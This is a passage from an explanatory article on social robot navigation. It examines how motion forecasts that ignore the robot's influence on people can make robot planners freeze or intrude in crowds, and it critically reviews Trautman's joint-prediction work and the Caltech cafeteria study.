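# Freezing and Intrusion: How Wrong Models of People Mislead Machines That Share Their Space

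## How machines plan a path among people

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that studies how machines move through space that people are also using. It covers delivery robots in hospitals, carts in warehouses and robot guides in museums, and driverless cars face much the same problem at higher speed. All of these machines need a human model as well as a floor plan, because whether a gap will still be open in two seconds depends on where the people around it walk. A human model is a rule that uses current sensor readings to forecast what people will do next.

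A machine with a wrong model of people may find no acceptable path and stop in the middle of a crowd, or it may take a path through space that somebody was about to step into. Both problems still limit where robots can work. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* that robots are already common in warehouses, but that concerns about safety and efficiency keep them from moving freely in the same areas as human workers.

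### From sensors to motion

Most systems repeat the same loop while they move. Cameras or laser scanners register the surroundings, and tracking software works out each person's position and speed. A forecasting module predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds. A planner then gives each possible path for the machine a score, with lower scores for better paths. The machine starts along the path with the lowest score, then repeats the loop with new sensor readings.

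The simplest forecast for a moving person is the constant-velocity forecast, a prediction that each person keeps their present speed and direction. If $x(t)$ is a person's position on the floor and $v(t)$ their velocity, the predicted position $\tau$ seconds later is

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau\,v(t).$$

Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second should therefore be 3.9 metres further along the same line after three seconds. Nobody walks perfectly evenly, so engineers usually add a margin of uncertainty. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a common way to do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter treats a person's unknown changes of pace as random accelerations. Each new measurement reduces the uncertainty, but it grows with every step predicted ahead because there are no future measurements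 to correct it. An error of 0.2 metres per second in the estimated speed, for instance, puts the predicted position off by a metre after five seconds. On a floor plan, the forecast looks like a row of growing ellipses, and in a crowd the ellipses soon overlap.

Other human models can replace this one without changes to the rest of the loop. Stratton and colleagues ran the same robot controller with five of them. One ignored people, one treated them as standing still, and one assumed they moved at constant velocity. The fourth was a neural network trained on recorded paths, and the fifth was a planner that computes cooperative paths for the robot and the people together.

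The cost in that controller has three parts:

$$J = a_g J_g + a_d J_d + a_o J_o.$$

The term $J_g$ is the squared distance to the goal, so it rewards progress. $J_d$ adds up the robot's violations of each person's personal space, and $J_o$ penalises any position in which the robot would cross the edge of the workspace. The weights $a_g$, $a_d$ and $a_o$, which someone has to choose, set how much each term counts. A large $a_d$ makes the robot stay farther from people and take longer to reach its goal.

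Trautman uses a plainer cost, the length of the path plus penalties for colliding with anyone. Since the forecast is a probability distribution and not a single line, the planner looks for the path with the lowest average cost over everything the forecast allows:

$$J(f^R \mid z) = \int c(f^R, f)\; p(f \mid z)\; df.$$

Here $f^R$ is a candidate path for the robot, $f$ stands for the paths of all the people, $z$ is everything the sensors have observed so far, $c$ is the cost, and $p(f \mid z)$ is the forecast.

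A path computed once, at the start, would be out of date within seconds. An ideal planner would work out in advance a response to every possible sequence of observations, but this computation is intractable, and each additional person makes it harder. The usual compromise is receding-horizon planning, in which the machine plans some seconds ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again with new observations. This works well in many settings, but in crowds it matters that each plan is a fixed path that makes no allowance for what the sensors will detect along the way. The machine will have much more information about a person's movements by the time it gets close to them, yet the path must be acceptable under the current uncertainty.

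How good is a forecast? Researchers usually answer by running it on recordings of pedestrians and computing the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period. For $N$ people and $T$ time steps,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{x}_i(t) - x_i(t)\right\rVert .$$

If a forecast misses one person by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres at three successive steps, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.3 metres. Stratton and colleagues call ADE the standard measure in research on human motion prediction. It is easy to compute and compare, but it does not measure direction, so a half-metre miss towards the robot's path counts the same as a half-metre miss away from it. It also has no term for the machine's own plan, which cannot change the paths of people in a recording.

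### The independence assumption

The forecast $p(f \mid z)$ in the planner's cost has a gap in it. The robot's candidate path $f^R$ does not appear. The planner may compare a hundred paths, some bold and some timid, and it will set every one of them against the same predicted crowd. This is the independence assumption, the assumption that what people will do does not depend on what the machine does. In symbols,

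$$p(f \mid z, f^R) = p(f \mid z) \quad \text{for every } f^R.$$

Trautman describes such a model of pedestrian motion as "agnostic of the navigating robot".

The constant-velocity forecast explicitly assumes that people will not react to the machine's path. More elaborate systems often make the same assumption because of how engineers connect the predictor to the planner. *NavThinker* (2026), which proposes a closer coupling of forecasting and planning, notes that many existing systems train the predictor separately and pass its output to the planner as a fixed input. Even if the predictor has learned a great deal about how pedestrians react to one another, a planner that receives only a fixed forecast cannot represent how they would react to a different path.

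Forecasting a person's path without accounting for the robot's own actions often does no harm. A person crossing the far side of a station hall will take the same route whatever the robot does. But suppose a person and a robot are both approaching a narrow doorway. If the robot slows down, the person walks through first; if it keeps going, the person waits. The correct forecast of the person's path therefore depends on what the robot does.

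The doorway also shows the difference between a noisy model and a misspecified one. A noisy model has the right structure but imprecise values. It might predict that the person will reach the door in three seconds, give or take one, and better sensors or more data would narrow that margin. A misspecified human model has the wrong structure, not only the wrong values, for how people behave. If the model doesn't allow for the person waiting for the robot, narrowing the margin to a tenth of a second won't fix it. A large set of recordings won't necessarily fix it either. If people waited in half of the recorded encounters and walked on in the other half, a predictor could learn, accurately, to give each outcome a probability of one half. The planner would then treat the outcome as chance and try to keep clear of both possibilities, although much of the variation was a response to the robot.

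Trautman argues that the problem lies in the structure of the model, because a robot will freeze in a dense enough crowd even with a perfect forecast of every individual's path. A model can also err in the opposite direction by assuming that people always give way. It includes their response to the robot but gets it wrong, so it will fail whenever someone is looking at a phone or does not feel like moving.

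### Freezing and intrusion

A robot freezes when it stops or takes needless detours because its planner rates every useful action as unsafe. Waiting while a child runs past is not freezing, because the wait is necessary. Trautman points out that in a typical case of freezing, a workable path exists but the planner fails to find it. *TASC* (2026), on service robots in crowds, attributes freezing to planners that do not model how people make room for the robot, and includes unnecessary manoeuvres as well as stops.

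Freezing wastes time, and it can also be dangerous. Evasive paths carry their own risk. In one of Trautman's runs in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. A robot that stops in a busy passage also becomes an obstacle that people have to squeeze around. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this with a planner that steers away from a "potential freezing zone", defined as an area where the robot could freeze or be obtrusive to humans. Stopping also takes time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) notes that a robot can still be some distance from an obstacle and yet be unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's own motion. If a planner runs out of acceptable paths while the robot is moving at speed, the robot may also be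 unable to stop safely.

Intrusion means moving into space that people need at that moment, because the planner wrongly expects them to be elsewhere or to give way. It can cause a collision. Even when it doesn't, it forces people to brake, swerve or wait, and the machine may have to brake hard itself and lose the time the move was meant to save. Intrusion is therefore inefficient as well as dangerous, though much of the delay falls on other people and isn't counted in the machine's cost function.

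*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (August 2026) shows in simulation how closely intrusion and freezing are linked. Its planner samples many possible manoeuvres and weighs them by cost. The basic version used only pedestrians' positions at the time of planning, so it collided with people who walked into paths that had been clear. A version that added a cost for the space people were likely to occupy next had no collisions in 300 trials, but it was more cautious. In dense crowds the average path grew from 14.43 to 18.75 metres, and the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 7% to 59% as crowds became denser. The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, in which no collision-free path exists at the time of planning, and attributes it to the design of the cost function, which engineers can adjust. The distinction is fair, but a robot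 that fails to arrive in more than half of its runs is still of little use.

### From museum guides to the "freezing robot"

The modern history of the problem starts in museums. In May 1997 a robot called RHINO gave tours at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports 47 hours of operation, 18.6 kilometres of travel, more than 2,000 visitors and six low-speed collisions that caused no damage. A successor, MINERVA, worked in a Smithsonian museum for two weeks. *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000) reports that it travelled more than 44 kilometres, at speeds of up to 163 centimetres per second.

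RHINO steered with the dynamic window approach, introduced shortly before in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996). Every quarter of a second, the method considers only the combinations of forward speed and turning rate that the motors can reach in that time. It discards any from which the robot could not stop safely, then picks the one with the best mix of speed, heading towards the goal and clear space ahead. Roboticists call this kind of planner reactive because it responds to current sensor readings and does not predict people's movements. It treats a visitor as an obstacle at the spot where the sensors found them.

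Visitors, meanwhile, reacted to RHINO all the time. The robot blew its horn when people stood in its way, and Burgard and colleagues describe visitors who repeatedly stepped in front of it to hear the sound again. Others blocked its path for long periods or tried to drive it towards a staircase. The team concluded that the safety of such a system must not depend on people behaving in any particular way. This early evidence clearly showed that people's movements depended on the robot, but also that it could not rely on them to make room.

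Researchers were slow to build that dependence into their planners. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used a "predict-then-act" architecture, which forecasts how people will move and then plans a path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named the resulting failure the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates all forward paths as unsafe.

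Researchers still disagree about the remedy and hold four broad views. Trautman and Krause proposed joint prediction, one probability distribution over the future paths of the people and the machine together, so that the forecast can include a path on which everybody adjusts a little. Others favour conditional prediction, a forecast of what people will do given a particular plan of the machine, because, as *CARE* (2026) observes, different robot actions may lead to different human futures. Sceptics of both would keep the forecast as simple as assuming constant velocity and rely on fast replanning to correct its mistakes. A fourth group would have the machine track how far to trust its human model, for instance by adjusting its margins of uncertainty to the errors it has observed. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that calibration alone does not determine what a robot should do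 when those margins leave the planner too little room.

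## How independent prediction causes both freezing and intrusion

A planner that forecasts people's movements without regard to the robot can freeze. The oldest explanation is that the forecast becomes too vague. Within a few seconds the people nearby could be almost anywhere, so a careful planner can't find a safe place for the robot to go. Trautman argues instead that a robot would freeze even if the forecast were exact. Each explanation is right about some situations, and they call for different remedies.

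### Uncertainty grows with time

Suppose a person is walking down the middle of a corridor, and the robot's estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. About 95% of errors fall within two standard deviations. Under a constant-velocity forecast, an error in speed adds up into an error in position, so the standard deviation of the person's sideways position after $\tau$ seconds is

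$$\sigma(\tau) = 0.3\,\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2\sigma(3) = 1.8 \text{ metres}.$$

To have a 95% chance of missing this person three seconds from now, a planner must stay out of a band that reaches 1.8 metres to either side of the predicted position. That band is 3.6 metres wide, so the band around a single pedestrian can fill a 3-metre-wide corridor.

In most filters the uncertainty grows faster still, because people also change pace. The Kalman filter that Trautman describes carries uncertainty forward by the rule

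$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}.$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty about a person's position and velocity $t$ steps ahead. The matrix $A$ moves the person forward in time at constant velocity, $W$ is the size of their random changes in speed, and $F$ adds those changes to the velocity. The first term turns uncertainty about speed into uncertainty about position, and the second adds new uncertainty at every step. Trautman notes that the prediction soon becomes uninformative unless $W$ is small.

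In *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (2010), Du Toit and Burdick simulated a disc-shaped robot one metre across, with two agents of the same size coming towards it side by side. The agents' centres were four metres apart, leaving three metres of clear floor between them. With the simulation's noise settings, the standard deviation of each agent's predicted position grew from 0.1 metres to about one metre in five seconds. The planner had to keep the chance of hitting each agent below 1% at every step. Because of the growing uncertainty, a standard receding-horizon planner could not find a way between the agents and planned a route around both of them.

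Du Toit and Burdick's remedy relies on the robot continuing to take measurements as it moves. The next measurement can't be known in advance, but any measurement will reduce the uncertainty. They therefore had the planner assume that the most probable measurement would arrive at each future step, which leaves the centre of the forecast unchanged and stops its spread from growing. The robot then planned a path straight between the agents. In 200 further simulations, with two agents crossing the robot's route from opposite sides, the new planner found a shorter path than the standard one in 72% of cases, and a path at least 10% shorter in 37.5%. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) shows the same contrast for a car. Uncertainty about another car's speed kept growing in a plan made once, at the start, but levelled off quickly when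 the planner took new measurements along the way.

Some engineers avoid probabilities and plan for the worst case, which makes the problem worse. A person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square metres after two seconds. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty*, point out that worst-case forecasts can leave the planner with no feasible path. Their method shrinks the forecast by using an obstacle's past motion to estimate which manoeuvres it actually makes. In a crowd the regions overlap, and Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, describe how the conservative predictions for everyone nearby combine to block every movement the robot could make.

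Tighter forecasts clearly help unfreeze robots in cases like these. If the person in the 3-metre corridor is half a metre wide and walks with their centre 1.0 metre from the left wall, there are 1.75 metres of floor on their right. A robot that needs 1.1 metres, including clearance, has 0.65 metres to spare. With the same uncertainty about sideways speed, the two-standard-deviation margin grows to 0.65 metres in just under 1.1 seconds, so a planner looking three seconds ahead will reject the gap even though the robot would fit comfortably.

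### The argument that perfect forecasts do not cure freezing

Now put a second person in the corridor. Trautman's argument starts from the expected cost $J(f^R \mid z)$, the average cost of a robot path $f^R$ over everything the forecast allows. Suppose the planner somehow has the exact path that each of $n$ people will take, written $\bar f_1, \dots, \bar f_n$. All the probability in the forecast then sits on those paths, and the average reduces to a single value:

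$$J(f^R \mid \bar f\,) = c(f^R, \bar f_1, \dots, \bar f_n).$$

The best the robot can do is to take the cheapest path against that fixed crowd:

$$J^*_n = \min_{f^R} \; c(f^R, \bar f_1, \dots, \bar f_n).$$

Since $c$ is path length plus collision penalties, adding a person may add a penalty to some candidate paths, but it can't shorten any path or remove a penalty, so $J^*_{n+1} \ge J^*_n$. In a fixed area, each additional person tends to close off one of the better routes, so the robot has to accept a longer path or a collision. Trautman concludes that $J^*_n$ rises without bound as people fill the area, and that a real forecast, with its uncertainty, can only make matters worse.

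In the corridor, two people walking abreast towards the robot are enough to cause this. Each is half a metre wide, and their centres are 1.0 and 2.0 metres from the left wall. The robot still needs 1.1 metres.

| What the people do | Gap at left wall | Gap between them | Gap at right wall | Does the robot fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight on | 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 0.75 m | No |
| Each step 0.3 m outward | 0.45 m | 1.10 m | 0.45 m | Yes, exactly |
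| Both move 0.35 m to the left | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | 1.10 m | Yes, exactly |

The corridor always has two metres of free width, nearly twice what the robot needs, but it is split into three pieces. The top row already assumes an exact forecast, so better tracking will not open a gap. A pedestrian stepping 0.3 metres aside will. Pedestrians routinely do this for each other, but a forecast that ignores the robot has no basis for including it. Trautman illustrates the same situation with people walking shoulder to shoulder in an otherwise sparse crowd. The robot goes all the way around them, although they would have let it through.

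Later papers often cite this result. Fan and colleagues repeat it as established, and so do Trautman and Patel (2020) in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*. Trautman and Patel add that bounding the uncertainty, as Du Toit and Burdick did, cannot prevent freezing. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Move Beyond Trajectories*, in their review of earlier work. But Trautman co-wrote two of these three papers, and all three refer back to the original argument instead of testing it again, so the argument still depends on its own premises.

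### How much the argument proves

The argument applies only when the people leave no gap wide enough for the robot. Trautman accepts that better forecasts of individuals solve the problem below some threshold of crowd density. That threshold is hard to locate because average density is a poor guide to whether a gap exists. Two people in a ten-metre stretch of the example corridor amount to only one person per 15 square metres, yet they block it from wall to wall. A station hall with ten times that density may have a clear lane down one side. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* puts the failures of planners that assume independence at densities anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre. That range is hard to narrow from other work because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) observes, many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities.

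The phrase "without bound" is too strong, because whether the cost has a limit depends on the cost function. If the planner adds a separate penalty for each person the robot would hit, the cost of forcing a way through rises as the crowd thickens. If it applies one fixed penalty for any collision, the cost can never exceed that penalty plus the length of the direct route. Standing still also limits the cost, as long as waiting has a finite cost and nobody walks into the robot. Crowd size is limited too, because only so many people fit into a fixed area. But freezing doesn't require an infinite cost. The robot will stop as soon as the lowest-cost way forward costs more than stopping, and two people and a modest penalty are enough for that.

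There is a similar overstatement in the claim that uncertainty can only raise the cost. An exact forecast of a blocked corridor looks worse to a planner than a vague forecast that gives the corridor some chance of being clear. What does hold is a statement about averages, which Trautman and Patel include in the slides for their paper. A planner that learns the future before choosing will pay, on average, no more than one that has to choose first:

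$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f^R} J(f^R \mid \text{the future})\Big] \;\le\; \text{the cost of the best possible policy without that knowledge}.$$

If even the left-hand side is too high in a dense crowd, better forecasting cannot bring the cost down to an acceptable level. This more careful version of the argument survives the objection about vague forecasts, but it still relies on one more premise, which is the weakest.

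The argument assumes that people's true paths are already settled before the robot has chosen its own. If people respond to the robot, there is no single set of true paths. Write $r(f^R)$ for the paths people would take in response to a robot path $f^R$. The real cost of a plan is then

$$c\big(f^R, \, r(f^R)\big),$$

whereas the argument scores every plan against the same $\bar f$. Suppose the two people in the corridor step aside whenever the robot keeps coming, and walk straight on whenever it stops. If the planner starts from a forecast that they will walk straight on, its best plan is to stop. The robot stops, the people walk straight on, and the forecast comes true. If it starts from a forecast that they will part, its best plan is to go ahead. The robot goes ahead, the people part, and that forecast comes true as well. Compared with what actually happened, both forecasts are perfect,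 but only one of them freezes the robot.

Trautman notes that an observation of a person may depend on what the robot does, but the proof then holds everyone's path fixed, so it establishes less than its usual summary suggests. A perfect forecast of where people would walk *if they took no notice of the robot* does not prevent freezing, but a perfect forecast of how they would respond to each of the robot's possible plans would prevent it wherever people are willing to make room. The argument is therefore a good reason to drop the independence assumption, which Trautman proposes to do with joint models, but it is not a reason to think that forecast quality is unimportant.

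Engineers face the same circularity when they try to put a guaranteed margin around their forecasts. They commonly record how far people stray from their predicted paths, then choose a safety radius that covers, say, 95% of the errors. But the new radius changes how the robot drives, which changes how people react, so the recorded errors no longer describe their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls it an endogenous distribution shift, meaning a change in people's behaviour caused by the robot's own adjustment. Both papers propose measuring and adjusting repeatedly, and Binny derives the conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, Binny's procedure raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other methods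 that set their margins from recorded errors.

Trautman's first experiment used more than eight minutes of video filmed above the doorway of a university building in Zurich, where people often walk through oncoming groups. In each of ten runs, a simulated robot got the start and goal of one real pedestrian and had to cross the same crowd while everyone else followed their recorded paths. An independent planner took a longer route than the pedestrian in nine of the ten runs, usually by going around the outside of the group. Its paths were about 6% longer on average and 13% longer in the worst case.

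These detours are modest. They are good evidence against independent forecasts as engineers build them, but they don't show that perfect forecasts fail. The people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whom the robot replaced, so an exact forecast of their paths would have included the gap. The planner missed it because it extrapolated from how people were walking before they made room. The experiment also can't show what happens when a robot takes a different path from that pedestrian's, since people in a recording won't move for it.

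*HiCrowd* (2026) gives some idea of how much that limitation affects results, because it tested planners both with simulated people who react to the robot and with recorded people who don't. Among people who reacted, standard planners had high success rates but took longer than the method the paper proposes. Among recorded people, planners trained by trial and error in simulation collided more often, while more conventional ones needed more time and made more last-moment corrections. Holding people's paths fixed can therefore expose either failure, depending on the planner.

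### From the same forecast to intrusion

In the Zurich test, the independent planner was mostly too cautious, but in one run it passed within 8 pixels of a pedestrian. A person's shoulders span about 13 pixels in that video, and the real pedestrians never came closer than 11 pixels in any of the ten runs. A planner that usually keeps too far away can still come too close in several ways.

One of them is a side effect of the cure for growing uncertainty. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* reasons that because the robot will replan anyway, the planner can hold the spread of the forecast constant at the level of the measurement noise. Suppose that level is 0.1 metres, so the planner keeps 0.2 metres clear on either side of a person's predicted position. If the actual standard deviation three seconds ahead is 0.9 metres, as in the corridor, the person will be outside that band about 82%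 of the time instead of 5%. This can be reasonable, because the band reflects the information the robot will have when it arrives rather than what it has now, and a robot that can still change course may safely start down a path it later abandons. But it may be unable to change course because it is moving too fast or other people have closed in behind it. Du Toit and Burdick describe their plans as "more aggressive" for this reason, and their simulated agents did not react to the robot.

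A more ordinary cause of intrusion is an error in predicted speed. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the point where their path crosses the robot's. The planner predicts that they will keep walking at 1.2 metres per second and reach the point in 5 seconds. The robot can clear the point in 4.5 seconds, so it goes. But the person walks at 1.5 metres per second and arrives after 4 seconds, while the robot is still in the way, and one of them has to brake or swerve.

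Average displacement error (ADE), the usual measure of accuracy, barely reflects what went wrong. At one, two, three and four seconds the forecast is off by 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, which gives an ADE of 0.75 metres. If the person had walked at 0.9 metres per second instead, the errors, and therefore the ADE, would have been the same size, but the person would have reached the crossing after 6.7 seconds, more than two seconds after the robot had left.

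A planner that allows for uncertainty in the person's speed can still freeze. Suppose it treats the speed as 1.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.3. Anybody walking faster than 1.33 metres per second will reach the point before the robot is clear of it, and the chance of that is about one in three. To reduce the risk to 1%, the robot would have to be clear in about 3.2 seconds. If it can't move that fast, it has to wait, and if people keep coming, it may wait for a very long time.

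The same forecast can produce either failure, depending on how much spread the engineer gives it. With a small spread the robot cuts in front of people, and with a realistic spread it never sets off. A setting in between may work well enough when few people are about or when the robot can brake hard. Replanning will also catch some mistakes in time, since in the crossing example the person is already 0.3 metres ahead of the forecast after one second. But no amount of spread represents how people at a crossing often look at the machine and adjust. If the person slowed from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second, the robot would regain its half-second. If they hurried to get across first, it ought to wait. Both *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* and Sun and colleagues trace overcautious and overaggressive robots to the same source, a planner that treats people as obstacles that do not react.

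People's reactions to the robot also cause errors in predicting their speed. Suppose someone 3 metres from the crossing slows to 0.6 metres per second to see what the robot will do. A constant-velocity forecast assumes they will keep that pace and predicts that they will arrive in 5 seconds. If the robot needs 4 seconds, it will go. But because the robot seems to be hesitating, the person returns to their normal 1.2 metres per second and reaches the crossing in 2.5 seconds. The tracker measured their speed correctly throughout, but the forecast treated a response to the robot as a habit of the person. A model that includes people's responses but expects too much yielding makes the reverse mistake, which also leads to intrusion.

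The last route begins with freezing itself. When every plan looks bad, the planner still picks the least bad one, unless a rule makes the robot stop. The differences between the plans may then be smaller than the errors in the forecast, so the choice is close to arbitrary. A new measurement may also reverse the ranking, which is why Fan and colleagues count swinging back and forth between two directions as a form of freezing. People have trouble stepping out of the way of a robot that keeps changing direction.

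Such a robot often ends up at the edge of the room, because the crowd's predicted positions overlap least there. Trautman blames this wall-hugging for many of the unsafe runs in the cafeteria. Hugging the wall can also put the robot in the way of people who are trying to make room for it. In the corridor, the widest predicted gaps are the two along the walls, at 0.75 metres each, so the robot's least bad plan is to squeeze past on one side. The two people see it coming and each step 0.3 metres outward to let it through the middle, which shrinks the gap it is heading for to 0.45 metres just as it gets there.

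## The view that people and machine must be predicted together

In the corridor, two people stepped apart to let a robot through the middle while the robot headed for the wall. Trautman and Krause's remedy is joint prediction, which lets the planner compare a future in which everybody moves over a little with futures in which somebody has to stop.

Joint prediction reflects how pedestrians move through a busy passage. They rarely wait for a clear lane. They walk towards gaps that are slightly too narrow and rely on others to widen them, which a planner that accepts only existing gaps cannot do. Joint prediction is also supported by a trial of nearly 500 runs among people who had received no instructions, a kind of evidence that is rare in this field.

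### Interacting Gaussian processes

The original joint model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts from separate forecasts. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over paths across the floor. Each person has one, based on their movements so far. The robot has one too, with its destination entered as if someone had already measured its final position there. In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, combined them as follows:

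$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^R, f)\;p(f^R \mid z^R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f^i \mid z^i).$$

Without $\psi$, this would be the independence assumption again. The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term $\psi$ makes any future unlikely in which two parties come too close:

$$\psi(f^R, f) = \prod_{i<j}\;\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f^i(\tau) - f^j(\tau)\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)\right).$$

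The first product runs over every pair, including the robot, and the second over every future time step. (The paper prints the distance without the square, but $h$ is a length, so the units match only if the distance is squared.) The safety margin $h$ sets how far apart two parties must be before the term has little effect. The strength $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how unlikely a close approach becomes. At $\alpha = 0$ the term equals 1 and the forecasts are independent. At $\alpha = 1$ and $h = 0.5$ metres, the factor for one pair at one moment is 0 if they are in the same place, 0.39 at half a metre and 0.86 at a metre.

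Suppose the robot drives down the middle of the corridor, half a metre to the side of each person's path, and passing them takes three time steps. If both people walk straight on, $\psi$ contains six factors of 0.39, which multiply to 0.0037. If each steps 0.3 metres outward, the distances grow to 0.8 metres, the factors rise to 0.72 and their product is 0.14. The separate forecasts consider sidesteps less likely than walking straight. With a sideways standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and each sidestep counted as one deviation, two of them reduce the probability density to 0.37 of its peak. But 0.37 times 0.14 is 0.052, so the future in which the people part is still 14 times as probable as the one in which they don't. (The distance between the two people, left out here, would favour parting as well.)

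The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths,

$$(f^{R*}, f^*) = \arg\max_{f^R,\, f}\; p(f^R, f \mid z),$$

and sends the robot to the next point on $f^{R*}$. New measurements then update the distribution and the search starts again. The planner has no separate cost function, because the robot simply does what the forecast has it doing. In practice the program draws random paths for everyone from the separate forecasts and weights each combination by $\psi$.

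On the Zurich recordings, the independent planner took detours, while the joint planner's paths were on average about 2% shorter than those of the pedestrians it replaced. Trautman found that the joint planner predicted early in a run the opening that the crowd would make. He had not yet tested whether people would make an opening for a robot.

### The cafeteria study

The test took place over about three months in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the middle of a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. At lunchtime the hall usually held between five and thirty people. Signs at the doors warned them of filming and a robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Three overhead stereo cameras tracked them, and the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide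 with the robot. Trautman and colleagues attempted around 800 runs and collected 488, with five ways of steering:

- A noncooperative planner forecast each person separately, using detailed knowledge of where diners tend to go, then looked for a quick and safe path.
- The basic joint planner used interacting Gaussian processes with a single destination for each person.
- A second joint planner allowed for multiple goals, using the same knowledge of diners' destinations as the noncooperative planner.
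- A reactive planner, based on the dynamic window approach, drove straight towards the goal and changed only its speed.
- Six human operators steered the robot by remote control for 85 runs, keeping it in sight.

To learn where diners go, the team divided the floor into a grid, recorded how long people lingered in each cell and grouped the busy cells into hot spots. They then estimated how often people walk from one hot spot to another and how long it takes them. The noncooperative planner also used this information, so comparing it with the multiple-goal planner comes close to isolating the effect of the interaction term.

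For each run the team computed the average density of the crowd, scaled so that one person per square metre meant people standing shoulder to shoulder. Human operators found densities above 0.4 challenging and those above 0.8 extremely difficult. A run counted as unsafe if the robot's supervisor had to make an emergency stop. The supervisor was supposed to do this when the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

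The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, the basic joint planner in 28% of 89, and the multiple-goal planner in 19% of 108. The basic joint planner had less information about each diner than the noncooperative planner, yet it needed less than half as many emergency stops per run. This is good evidence that a rough model of how people and a robot adjust to each other can be more useful than a detailed model of each person alone.

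Trautman and colleagues summarise the results by calling the multiple-goal planner more than three times as safe. But the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The published charts sort the runs into bands by density:

| Crowd density | Noncooperative: unsafe runs | Basic joint: unsafe runs | Joint with multiple goals: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
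| Band 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| Band 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| Band 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| Band 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Band 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Band 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Densest | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| All runs | 80 of 126 | 25 of 89 | 21 of 108 |

About 69% of the multiple-goal planner's runs fall in the three sparsest bands, against 41% of the noncooperative planner's. If both joint planners had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, with their unsafe rates in each band unchanged, about 32% of runs would have been unsafe with multiple goals and 42% with the basic model. The noncooperative planner's unsafe rate would still be about twice that of the multiple-goal planner and one and a half times that of the basic version. In the two densest bands, above roughly 0.8 people per square metre, all three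 planners usually failed.

The reactive planner never had an unsafe run, because the team had tuned it to stop in time, but this made it slower. In crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the hall to empty. The multiple-goal planner was nearly as quick as the human operators at most densities. However, the 0.55 limit applies to a very simple planner that could not steer around anybody. It also kept the robot completely still when blocked, whereas the joint planners kept it turning on the spot in search of a way through. Diners can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting or switched off, and Trautman and colleagues suspect that the turning helped the joint planners.

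The study has other limits. Trautman, who designed the joint planner, was the safety operator in every run, so he decided which runs counted as unsafe. He also walked within a few metres of the robot, and people may have been making room for him. About 300 attempted runs are missing from the results. The robot was originally a low base with a laptop and a single camera on an arm, and diners hardly noticed it once the density exceeded 0.3. The team filled it out to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can't make way for a robot they haven't seen, so the joint planner's success partly depended on these changes. All the runs took place in one dining hall at a technical university, where people may be unusually well disposed towards robots.

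### What the interaction term should contain

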